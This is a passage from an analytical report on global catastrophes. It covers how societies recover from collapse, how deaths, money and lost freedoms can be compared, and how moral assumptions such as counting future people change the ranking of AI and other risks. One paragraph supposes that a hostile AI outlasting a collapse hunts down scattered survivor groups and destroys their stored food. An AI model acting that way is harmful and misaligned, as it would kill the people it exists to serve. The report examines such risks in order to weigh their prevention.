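Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or preventing others from recovering. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, so damage in one place can quickly become global, as happened with COVID-19. This is a good reason to expect damage to spread but a much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because connections also let undamaged regions send food, equipment and engineers. The step from worldwide disorder to irreversible collapse is the least supported part of the argument. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less likely than the decisive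 one, but proposes computer simulations to test the idea further.

### Recovery from past disasters

The Black Death killed a quarter to a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and about a tenth of the world's population, according to A Happier World, a video series that draws on William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little to hold back the continent's technology or economy. Some historians think it helped. Survivors had more land and goods each, and the shortage of workers raised wages, which gave employers a reason to invest in labour-saving machines.

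Hiroshima recovered much faster. The atomic bomb of August 1945 killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, a few trains were running and the water pumps were working. The population returned to its earlier level within a decade. Whole countries recovered too. By the end of the 1950s, both Japan and West Germany were producing more than they had before the war.

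*Disasters and History* points out that some disasters kill many people but leave buildings and equipment intact, while others destroy property but kill relatively few. The Black Death left farms and workshops standing. Hiroshima lost most of its buildings, but the rest of Japan could send workers and supplies. The United States, whose factories were undamaged, later gave Japan aid. A worldwide nuclear war would both kill people and destroy property, and it would leave far fewer places able to help.

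Some places took much longer to recover or never did. Rome did not regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the city's decline. Cahokia, a large Native American city near present-day St. Louis, lost half its people within fifty years. Just over a century later, people had abandoned the city and the region for hundreds of kilometres around it, and nobody rebuilt the city, according to *a people’s history of collapse*. In both cases, societies elsewhere carried on. No past collapse killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so there is no direct historical evidence of what would happen after a larger one.

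### How many survivors would be enough?

Few people have studied this question. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for it and that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. She assessed whether a collapse of food, water, power and government would lead to extinction within about a generation, starting from three death tolls.

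| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

In each case, many of the initial survivors would starve or die fighting over supplies. The rest could live on stored food for one to ten years while they learned to farm or fish. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and others could learn from them or from books. Rodriguez thought extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people, but a drought or disease outbreak could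 easily wipe out such a small group.

Much of this optimism comes from the number of separate groups. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that the chance would be higher if they were not. A 5% chance of something that killed every group, such as a germ that reached all of them, would make extinction more than 150 times as likely.

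Even if people survived, rebuilding modern technology could take a long time. In a draft, Rodriguez considered a scenario in which the survivors' descendants had gone back to hunting and gathering. Humanity took 200,000 to 300,000 years to develop modern technology the first time. Books, surviving machines and scrap materials might make a second attempt 3 to 90 times faster, although people have already used up many of the most accessible natural resources. Rodriguez estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions.

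Rodriguez then assumed that only a natural disaster could stop the recovery, and that the chance of this was one in 870,000 each year. That gives a risk of about 0.01% over 100 years and less than 4% over 33,000 years. On this basis, Rodriguez put the odds of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

Those odds look too high, because things other than a natural disaster could stop a recovery. The industrial revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about how much luck it involved. Birth rates might stay low, and a small population would probably invent things more slowly. When publishing the draft, Rodriguez warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. Rodriguez had also become more pessimistic by then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

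The historical cases and the estimates make very different assumptions about what survives.

| Evidence | People | Knowledge | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | At least half of Europeans | Most crafts and institutions survived | Land, buildings and tools intact |
| Hiroshima | Most of the city and nearly all of Japan | Experts available elsewhere | Help from outside the city |
| Rodriguez on extinction | 800,000 to 4 billion at first | Farming and survival skills, learned where necessary | Stored food for one to ten years |
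| Rodriguez on technology | Enough to avoid early extinction | Books and some inherited skills | Leftover machines, but less accessible fuel |
| A Happier World on 99% deaths | 80 million | Humanity's written knowledge and some specialists | Some machines and buildings; easily mined coal running out |

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the subject for *How Worlds Collapse*, summarised its conclusions in a comment on A Happier World's script. Belfield thinks that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be permanent, though neither can be ruled out, and that the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. All the evidence above suggests that enough people, knowledge and resources would probably survive for someone to rebuild. A harsh regime might recover faster than its neighbours because it could force people to work, and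 then spread its rule to them. Rodriguez's odds of recovery leave out this possibility, as well as another war or engineered epidemic, because the only later catastrophes they include are natural ones.

### Why past recoveries may mislead

People can study humanity's record of disasters only if humanity survived them. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each go through ten great disasters. If each disaster has a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 350 worlds survive all ten, but if the chance is 50%, only about one does. Historians on any surviving world would find the same record of ten disasters and ten recoveries, whether the chance was 10% or 50%.

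This problem is much smaller for local disasters, because outsiders can record them. We know that Cahokia failed and Hiroshima recovered. But Hiroshima recovered quickly partly because outsiders helped, so the cases with the least bias are also the least like a global collapse. Records of local disasters are also incomplete. Native Americans in the region have no stories about Cahokia, and other societies may have disappeared without leaving enough evidence for anyone to notice.

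AI could also weaken the reasons for expecting recovery. If people had relied on AI to run farms, power stations and factories, fewer would know how to do that work themselves. A hostile AI that was still running could find scattered groups and attack them one after another, so their chances of survival would no longer be independent. It could also destroy the stored food that Rodriguez expects to keep people alive while they learn to farm.

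But a collapse would damage AI too. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and most would stop within days or weeks if nobody maintained them. A disaster severe enough to destroy modern industry would probably shut down an AI unless it already controlled robots that could do this work. Smaller AI models might help survivors, since many already run on an ordinary laptop. Someone with a laptop and a solar panel could ask one how to purify water or treat an infection.

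## Can deaths, money and lost freedoms be measured on one scale?

An analyst can use total expected deaths to compare an epidemic with a missile strike, because both kill people. Expected deaths are little help in comparing either one with a week without payments, or with a dictatorship that takes power without killing anyone. To rank all six reference scenarios, an analyst needs either a common unit for deaths, money and freedom or a way to rank them without one.

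### Five measures of harm

Observers agree on deaths more readily than on other harms. Annotators who classified about 100 AI incidents for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified death more consistently than any other harm (Hoffmann and Frase, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, 2023). But a death count leaves out people who survive with injuries, and it gives the death of a child the same weight as the death of someone with a few weeks to live.

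Health researchers deal with both problems by counting disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or lost years of healthy life:

DALYs = (deaths × years of life lost per death) + (cases of illness × disability weight × years of illness)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. A blackout that killed 100 people who each had five years left would cause 500 DALYs, while an explosion that killed 100 people with 50 years left would cause 5,000. If contaminated water made 10,000 people ill for six months, at a weight of 0.2, the illness would add 1,000. DALYs leave out lost savings and lost freedom, and many people object to counting an old person's death as a smaller loss than a young person's.

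Monetary totals cover buildings, production and savings, but they often leave out the dead. The earthquake in Kobe, Japan, in January 1995 did about $30 billion of damage to property, killed more than 5,000 people and injured more than 25,000. According to *Economics of Catastrophes*, the human losses exceed the property losses once lives are given a monetary value. Monetary totals also give more weight to the losses of the rich, because a flooded mansion can add more to the total than a flooded village of cheap houses.

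Engineers measure power cuts in customer-hours, the number of customers who lose power multiplied by the hours they go without it. This is easy to calculate from a utility's records, but it may count a hospital the same as an empty holiday flat.

An ordinal scale sorts events into ranked levels, such as negligible to catastrophic, so it can include harms that nobody knows how to count. The levels show which of two events is worse but not by how much, which can make averages misleading. On the five-level rubric in the Delphi study, a risk that is certain to reach level 3 has an average severity of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5. But level 3 means at most 99 deaths, and level 5 means more than a million, so the second risk has at least 500,000 expected deaths.

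### The value of a statistical life

Governments usually put deaths and money on one scale by using the value of a statistical life, the amount of money they treat as equal to preventing one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of dying in a road accident this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) stresses that this figure values small reductions in risk, not a life as such.

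In the 1960s and 1970s, American officials used the victim's expected earnings instead, which put the cost of a retired person's death at almost nothing. Most estimates now come from comparing pay in jobs with different death rates, allowing for other differences between the jobs and the workers. If each worker earns $1,000 more a year in a job with one extra annual death per 10,000 workers, the value is again $10 million.

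For its 2013 guidance, the US Department of Transportation examined 15 wage studies based on a complete national count of deaths at work. It excluded six, including two whose estimates of about $22 million and $36 million it considered implausibly high. The other nine averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The department has since adjusted that figure only for inflation and rising incomes. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists the current value as $14.2 million for 2025.

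The wage evidence is open to dispute because workers may not know how dangerous a job is, and people who take dangerous jobs may have little power to demand more pay. A 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, challenges the whole idea that workers are paid extra for danger.

Economists can also ask people directly what they would pay for safety, but the answers often don't grow in proportion to the risk. Someone might offer $500 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death and only $600 to remove a risk five times as large. Those answers imply values of $5 million and $1.2 million for the same person's life. The $14.2 million figure is therefore much less precise than it looks, though it is a reasonable convention for comparing road schemes.

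### Do the thresholds for deaths and money match?

If a definition's thresholds for deaths and financial losses mark equally severe events, dividing the losses by the deaths gives the amount of money it treats as equivalent to one death. The table shows this amount for several definitions from earlier sections and for a Metaculus forecasting question, cited by Saeri and colleagues, about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses.

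| Definition | Deaths | Money | Implied price of one death | Compared with $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP harm event, Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | 141 times as high |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million | 14 times as high |
| California's SB 53, text in AGORA | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 times as high |
| Manifold question, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | About two-thirds |
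| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million | One-fourteenth |
| Delphi "catastrophic" level, Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 1/142 |

California's thresholds for deaths and property damage are fairly close in value. At $14.2 million each, 50 deaths come to $710 million, compared with $1 billion in damage. But the law counts a serious injury the same as a death, though American agencies usually value an injury at a fraction of a statistical life, as FMCSA, the federal regulator of trucks and buses, does in *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 51 injuries come to about $72 million, far below the property threshold.

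The LEAP and Delphi thresholds fail the test in opposite directions. The LEAP question's financial threshold of $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, 141 times its death threshold. The Delphi rubric's death threshold of one million is equivalent to $14.2 trillion, 142 times its financial threshold. No single value of life would make both pairs of thresholds consistent, because the dollar value per death implied by the LEAP question is 20,000 times that implied by the Delphi rubric.

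The rubric also weighs deaths against money inconsistently. Level 3 runs from one death and $1 million to 99 deaths and $100 million, or about $1 million per death throughout. Level 4 starts at the same ratio but ends at a million deaths and $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues originally started their top level at $10 billion too, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. That change made the mismatch ten times smaller.

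Thresholds for deaths and money can be useful even if they don't represent equal amounts of harm. A legislature might set a low threshold for deaths because it cares most about deaths, and a high one for money to avoid regulating every expensive software fault. But it is a mistake to treat the probability of crossing either threshold as the probability of a particular amount of harm.

Such a probability depends mainly on the threshold that is easier to reach, which in the LEAP question is probably the one for deaths. An accident that killed 60 people would count, but the NotPetya attack would have fallen far short of the $100 billion threshold, even though it did about $10 billion of damage, equivalent to some 700 deaths. The experts' 62% forecast for 2050 is therefore weak evidence of how likely a $100 billion loss is.

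Raising the death threshold to 7,000 to match the monetary threshold would lower that forecast by an amount that depends on how common very large disasters are relative to smaller ones. Suppose nearly all of the 62% comes from deaths. If AI disasters vary in size as wars do, with a power-law exponent of 0.67, the forecast falls to about 3.5%. The experts' own forecasts of a global catastrophe imply a much larger share of very large disasters, in which case the forecast falls only to about 26%.

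The Delphi rubric's financial threshold is easier to cross than its death threshold. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a $100 billion loss at 12% and the chance of a million deaths at 1%, and expects any disaster that deadly to cost at least $100 billion. The chance of a "catastrophic" outcome is then 12%, but in eleven out of twelve such outcomes fewer than a million people die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. Forecasters could avoid mixing the two harms by giving the chance of crossing each threshold and the chance of crossing both.

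### Why a price for small risks may fail in a disaster

The US Department of Transportation warns that a constant value of life is not appropriate for much larger risks. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, a person should be willing to pay $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death. The same formula gives $142,000 for a one in 100 chance, which most people couldn't pay in a year.

The same limit applies to a national disaster. At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths in the United States would come to $14.2 trillion, or about $42,000 for every American and nearly half of the country's annual output. If a tenth of humanity died, the total at the same value per death would be more than $11,000 trillion, roughly 100 times the world's annual output. No government could spend that much on prevention, so the total is no longer a useful guide to a budget.

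The formula could also give too low a figure. Road accidents kill one or a few people at a time, and families, employers and hospitals keep functioning. An epidemic that killed a million people in a few months could kill many of a region's nurses or both parents in a family. Wages in dangerous jobs don't show what people would pay to prevent that.

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert a catastrophic loss of life into the drop in wealth or consumption that would reduce people's welfare by the same amount. They find that it would be worth giving up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because a pandemic may also cause a deep recession. A share of consumption can't exceed 100%, so this method never values avoiding a catastrophe at more than people could pay.

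It still starts from the value of a statistical life and has to equate two very different losses. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* notes that lower consumption is a marginal loss, while death is a total loss for a fraction of the population. A country can share a 10% loss of income among everyone, which it can't do with deaths.

### Harms without a market price

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they usually can't. One event can cause both. A Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud singled out immigrants because it treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. It led to false accusations against thousands of families and pushed many into debt. Investigators can add up the debts, but they have no such figure for the discrimination.

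The annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this harmed the referee or the fans. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work.

An older scale in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, put the death of a small number of people at the same level as a significant disruption of civil liberties across a region or country. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) turned CSET's categories into a scale with ten kinds of harm and used a language model to rate incidents on it. Spot checks suggested that the model's ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, with more of the differences in qualitative categories such as civil rights.

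Mylius explicitly did not claim that the levels were equivalent across categories. Level 4 for lost privacy was meant only to be worse than level 3 for lost privacy. The Delphi rubric is adapted from this scale, but it sets the level by the worst harm, which requires the levels to be equivalent across categories. This rule would also give a million deaths followed by a dictatorship the same score as a million deaths alone.

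Some of the results are strange. Level 4 includes both an authoritarian takeover and a financial loss of $100 million, which is equivalent to about seven deaths. Authoritarian lock-in, meaning a regime that nobody can remove, is at level 5 with a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues admit that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

A rough calculation suggests that the higher figure is not excessive. If a regime ruled all 8 billion people for 50 years, they would live a combined 400 billion years under it. Suppose each of those years is only 1% worse than a year of freedom, on a scale where death is a 100% loss. The total loss is then 4 billion years of healthy life, which is equivalent to 100 million deaths if the average death takes away 40 healthy years.

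The result depends on the 1%, which is an invented figure, and on how many people live under the regime and for how long. At a weight of 1%, a dictatorship over 50 million people for ten years would be equivalent to 125,000 deaths. If the weight were 20%, because the regime imprisoned and tortured people on a large scale, it would be equivalent to 2.5 million.

This uncertainty is large enough to reverse a ranking. A 10% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. A 1% chance of global lock-in has an expected toll equivalent to 10,000 deaths if lock-in is as bad as a million deaths, but equivalent to a million if it is as bad as 100 million.

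### Ways to compare unlike harms

An obvious remedy is to ask people for the missing exchange rates. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be as bad as systematic voter suppression, and propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale. They had tested the thresholds in their own rubric only in a pilot with six experts.

A survey like that would at least make hidden assumptions explicit. But people who struggle to say what they would pay to avoid a risk five times as large will probably find it even harder to put a value on avoiding fifty years of dictatorship. Their answers may also depend on whether they have lived under one, and an average would hide that disagreement.

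Multi-criteria scoring avoids putting a direct price on freedom. Analysts score each event on several kinds of harm, choose a weight for each kind and add up the weighted scores. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| | Deaths | Economic loss | Lost freedom | Total if deaths have 60% of the weight | Total if freedom has 60% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 9 | 7 | 2 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
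| Seizure of power | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Financial crash | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

One set of weights gives deaths 60% and the other two harms 20% each. Another gives loss of freedom 60%, deaths 30% and economic loss 10%. Switching between them swaps the epidemic and the seizure of power in the ranking, although every score stays the same. Officials could therefore choose the weights to get the order they wanted. Publishing the results for several sets of weights would make this harder.

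The scores can also mislead. If an epidemic scores 9 for deaths and a coup scores 3, the epidemic might have killed three times as many people or a million times as many, depending on how the analyst built the scale.

Analysts can also keep the kinds of harm separate instead of adding them up. Under the European Union's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to any of these: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition, quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), gives no way to convert one kind of harm into another.

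Some catastrophes can still be ranked when their harms are listed separately. In the table, the epidemic is worse than the crash in every column, so it ranks higher however the columns are weighted. The order of the epidemic and the seizure of power depends on the weights, because each is worse than the other in at least one column. A government with one budget must still decide how much to spend on each. If it spends twice as much on preventing epidemics as on protecting elections, it has made an unstated trade-off between them.

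### A month without power

Even with agreed exchange rates between deaths, money and lost freedoms, analysts would have to decide what to include in the total. Suppose an AI system's error leaves a region of 10 million people without electricity for 30 days in winter. The region normally produces $50 billion of goods and services a month, and the blackout cuts that by 60%, or $30 billion.

The blackout affects 4 million electricity customers and amounts to 2.88 billion customer-hours. A one-day blackout for 120 million customers would have the same total but would probably do much less harm to each household and hospital, because batteries, fuel and stored food can last a day. Recording how many customers lost power for more than one day, three days and ten days would be more informative than the total.

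The harm also depends on how completely the region recovers. If production restarted 10% below normal and took two years to climb steadily back, the region would lose another $60 billion, twice what it lost in the blackout. Even a permanent shortfall of 1% would cost $6 billion a year, and after five years the total would exceed the blackout loss. Similarly, a curfew that lasted ten years would take away about 120 times as much of residents' freedom as one that ended with the month-long blackout.

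Suppose doctors attribute 40 deaths to the blackout, but statisticians later estimate 3,000 excess deaths, a gap similar to the one after Hurricane Maria. The monetary value of the deaths would be about $0.6 billion using the first count and $42.6 billion using the second.

Adding the losses together can count some of them twice. The table's figures are based on an assumed quick recovery, in which businesses make up a third of their lost production.

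| Loss | Simple sum | Corrected sum | Reason for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged property | $5 billion | $5 billion | None |
| Lost production | $30 billion | $20 billion | Businesses made up $10 billion later |
| Lost wages | $12 billion | $0 | Already part of lost production |
| Insurance payments | $4 billion | $0 | They move the cost of the damage to insurers |
| 3,000 excess deaths | $42.6 billion | $42.6 billion | None |
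| Future earnings of the dead | $1 billion | $0 | The value of a statistical life already reflects them |
| Total | $94.6 billion | $67.6 billion | |

The simple sum is 40% too high, although every entry is a real loss or payment that someone could document. Databases of AI incidents have a similar problem. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now uses a version of Mylius's scale with 13 categories, warns that one incident can appear in several, so adding up the categories would double-count some incidents. The tracker also rates each incident separately, which leaves out harm that builds up across many events. If the region had a hundred short blackouts in a year and employers gradually moved away, no single entry would show that loss.

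## How do moral assumptions change the order?

Two analysts could agree on every death and dollar lost in a disaster and still disagree about how bad it was, because they differ on whose losses count. The largest disagreement of this kind is about whether to count people who haven't been born yet. If they count, extinction could be vastly worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone; otherwise, it is only slightly worse.

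### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

A war that killed 99% of today's roughly 8 billion people would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add another 80 million. Someone who counts only people alive now should therefore consider the war almost as bad as extinction.

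The answer changes if future people count and the survivors could rebuild. Parfit noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives. On that estimate, killing the last 1% of people would eliminate more than a million times as many lives, counting future ones, as killing the first 99%. Parfit added that people who care little about the total amount of happiness could still agree with him, because extinction would also end art, science and moral progress.

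The best argument for counting only existing people is that someone who never exists can't lose anything. But big decisions affect who meets and has children, and so who exists a few generations later. If a government used up the world's resources, people born two centuries later might have poor lives, but most of them would never have been born under a different policy. If an act is bad only when it makes particular people worse off, it is hard to explain what the government did wrong.

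Ranking outcomes by total happiness has a different problem, which is that it implies a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and admitted that he had not found a theory that solved both problems.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) points out that how bad extinction is also depends on how people weigh suffering against happiness. Someone who gives very strong priority to preventing suffering may not think extinction is especially bad, and some people think it would be good because humans harm so many animals.

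### How the public answers

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

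Some participants answered one of four other versions of the question. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. The third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share who thought the difference between affecting 80% and affecting everyone was greater.

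| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. Their results mostly support this, though chance could explain the American result for sterilisation. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, and nobody should expect a future without any sadness. The experiments therefore show that many people's answers are easy to change, but not what people would conclude after careful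 thought.

A newer study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people's priorities are harder to change. In its surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. They thought prevention should be society's highest priority only if the chance was at least 30% and 40% respectively. In another survey, Americans ranked preventing extinction below improving healthcare, education and law and order, but above reducing car crashes.

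Coleman and colleagues then asked some Americans to consider a risk to a city of a million people before they considered extinction. This lowered the chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they ranked extinction against other problems. Teaching people to multiply probability by harm didn't change their priorities either. A government that wants to follow public opinion therefore can't work out the public's priorities from estimates of risk.

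### One comparison, several orders

Suppose a government can eliminate only one of two risks. One is a 0.1% chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people. The other is a 10% chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million. Which risk ranks higher depends on how the government counts the harm.

| Method | Extinction risk | Epidemic risk | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8 million | 1 million | Extinction, by 8 times |
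| Probability × logarithm of deaths | 0.0099 | 0.7 | Epidemic, by 71 times |
| Probability × deaths squared | 6.4 × 10^16 | 10^13 | Extinction, by 6,400 times |
| Expected lives lost, including 10^16 future lives | 10 trillion | 1 million | Extinction, by 10 million times |
| Expected deaths, ignoring chances below 1% | 0 | 1 million | Epidemic |

The logarithm used here is the power to which 10 must be raised to give the number of deaths, so it is 7 for 10 million deaths and about 9.9 for 8 billion. The best argument for using it is that it prevents one enormous, speculative scenario from overwhelming the others. But it is a poor measure of how much the deaths matter, because it treats an increase from 10 to 100 deaths as equal to an increase from 100 million to a billion. It also gives ten epidemics that each kill a million people a total of 60, but one that kills 10 million only 7. The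 logarithm is still useful for showing very different death tolls on one chart.

Less extreme weightings can also reverse the order. The epidemic ranks as worse if a disaster that kills ten times as many people counts as less than about 4.9 times as bad.

Counting future generations makes extinction 10 million times worse only if humanity is certain to recover from the epidemic. If an epidemic of that size had a 1% chance of eventually leading to extinction, it would add 0.1 percentage points (10% × 1%) to the chance of extinction, making the two risks about equally bad. So the more someone cares about future generations, the more their ranking depends on the chance of recovery after a collapse.

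### Extra weight for the worst case

Some safety rules treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. As TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains, engineers can set a limit of the form:

P(X ≥ x) ≤ C / x^α

Here C sets the overall strictness. An accident ten times as deadly must be ten times less likely if α is 1, and 100 times less likely if α is 2. According to *Flood risk evaluation*, the Dutch rule for industrial sites uses C = 0.001 and α = 2. A site's chance per year of killing ten or more people can then be at most one in 100,000, and its chance of killing 100 or more can be at most one in 10 million.

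The best argument for this extra weight is that a large disaster can overwhelm the hospitals and governments that would normally help. But if an analyst has already counted the deaths and losses that follow, the extra weight counts them twice. Extra weight can also conflict with fairness. Suppose the choice for a town of 1,000 people is between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 100 particular residents. Both options mean 100 expected deaths. Someone who gives large disasters extra weight would let the 100 die, although sharing the risk equally seems fairer.

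Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of people's choices and found more evidence against this kind of aversion than for it. Public opinion therefore only weakly justifies the extra weight, though regulators may have other reasons for it.

People can also give extra weight to the worst outcome of a choice. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* gives the example of a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At one, she is certain to see ten new species. At the other, she has a 60% chance of seeing 20 and a 40% chance of seeing none. The gamble averages 12 species, but many people would reasonably choose the certain ten.

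Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that this attitude, applied to humanity's future, sometimes favours extinction, because a future full of misery would be worse. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a trillion happy lives and a 30% chance of leading to a trillion equally miserable ones. The average outcome is good. But a cautious decision-maker who squares the chance of the good outcome gives it a weight of 49% and the bad outcome 51%, so extinction looks slightly better than survival.

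Pettigrew leaves open whether this is a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind the argument. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even someone very risk-averse might do better to reduce the dangers facing future people than to prevent those people from existing. That is a good practical answer where such dangers can be reduced, but the underlying problem remains that the worst case may be a terrible future rather than no future.

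### Priority for the worst off

Many people think it matters more to help someone whose life is going badly. A poor child who dies in an epidemic has had less of a life than a rich pensioner who loses some savings in a crash, so an analyst might give the child's loss extra weight.

This extra weight may change the order less than it seems to, because extinction would kill every other very poor person too. If all 10 million victims of the epidemic were very poor, and only they got extra weight, each would have to count about eight times as much as anyone else for the epidemic to match the extinction risk. But if a billion people were equally poor and all got the same extra weight, the extinction risk would remain worse however large that weight was.

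The most extreme version of this view, called maximin, judges an outcome only by how well off its worst-off people are. Parfit showed that it can give implausible results when outcomes contain different numbers of people. If every nation except France ceased to exist, and the French became much poorer but remained better off than the poorest nation had been, maximin would imply that this was an improvement, because the worst-off people who still existed would have better lives. Analysts can avoid this conclusion by comparing how badly a disaster affects people, including those it kills.

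### Ignoring very small chances

A government that always set its priorities by expected deaths could spend its whole budget on a far-fetched danger if someone claimed that enough lives were at stake. Ignoring dangers whose probability is below some limit would prevent this. It would also keep the government from basing decisions on probabilities that are little more than guesses.

A risk can fall below a limit simply because it is measured over a shorter period. A 0.1% annual risk is below a 1% limit, but over a century it amounts to a chance of about 9.5%. An official who ignored annual risks below 0.1% would also ignore an AI-related global catastrophe, which has a chance of about 0.08% a year based on the LEAP experts' forecast for 2050. It is more reasonable to judge a doubtful estimate by the strength of its evidence, because a well-supported estimate of one in 1,000 deserves more attention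 than an invented one.

### Can tyranny be worse than mass death?

During the Cold War, people argued whether it was better to be "red or dead". McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison was too narrow, partly because a nuclear war would also affect future generations. The same objection applies if we compare a dictatorship with an epidemic by considering only people alive now.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a regime takes over the world permanently, kills nobody and makes everyone's life a tenth worse. For the 8 billion people alive now, the expected loss equals 800,000 deaths, slightly less than the epidemic's million. If the regime also ruled over 10^16 future people, the expected loss would equal a trillion deaths. That is a million times worse than the epidemic but a tenth as bad as the extinction risk. The regime would be worse than extinction only if it made people's lives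 worse than not living.

The best argument for ranking tyranny above mass death is therefore that tyranny could last much longer than any epidemic. But nobody can know how long a regime will last. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Greaves would count this as an existential catastrophe because the best possible future, though it could still happen, has become very unlikely, which lowers the expected value of the future. On this view, an analyst can rank a regime by its chance of lasting without first proving that it is permanent.

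In another of Greaves's examples, AI has made a regime permanent, but only its leaders know this, so other people still hope to overthrow it. Everyone except the leaders would rank the takeover too low, even if they agreed completely about the value of freedom.

### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Governments may not need to settle these questions before they act. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine development, AI safety research, monitoring of waste water for new germs and measures against nuclear war.

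They estimate that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
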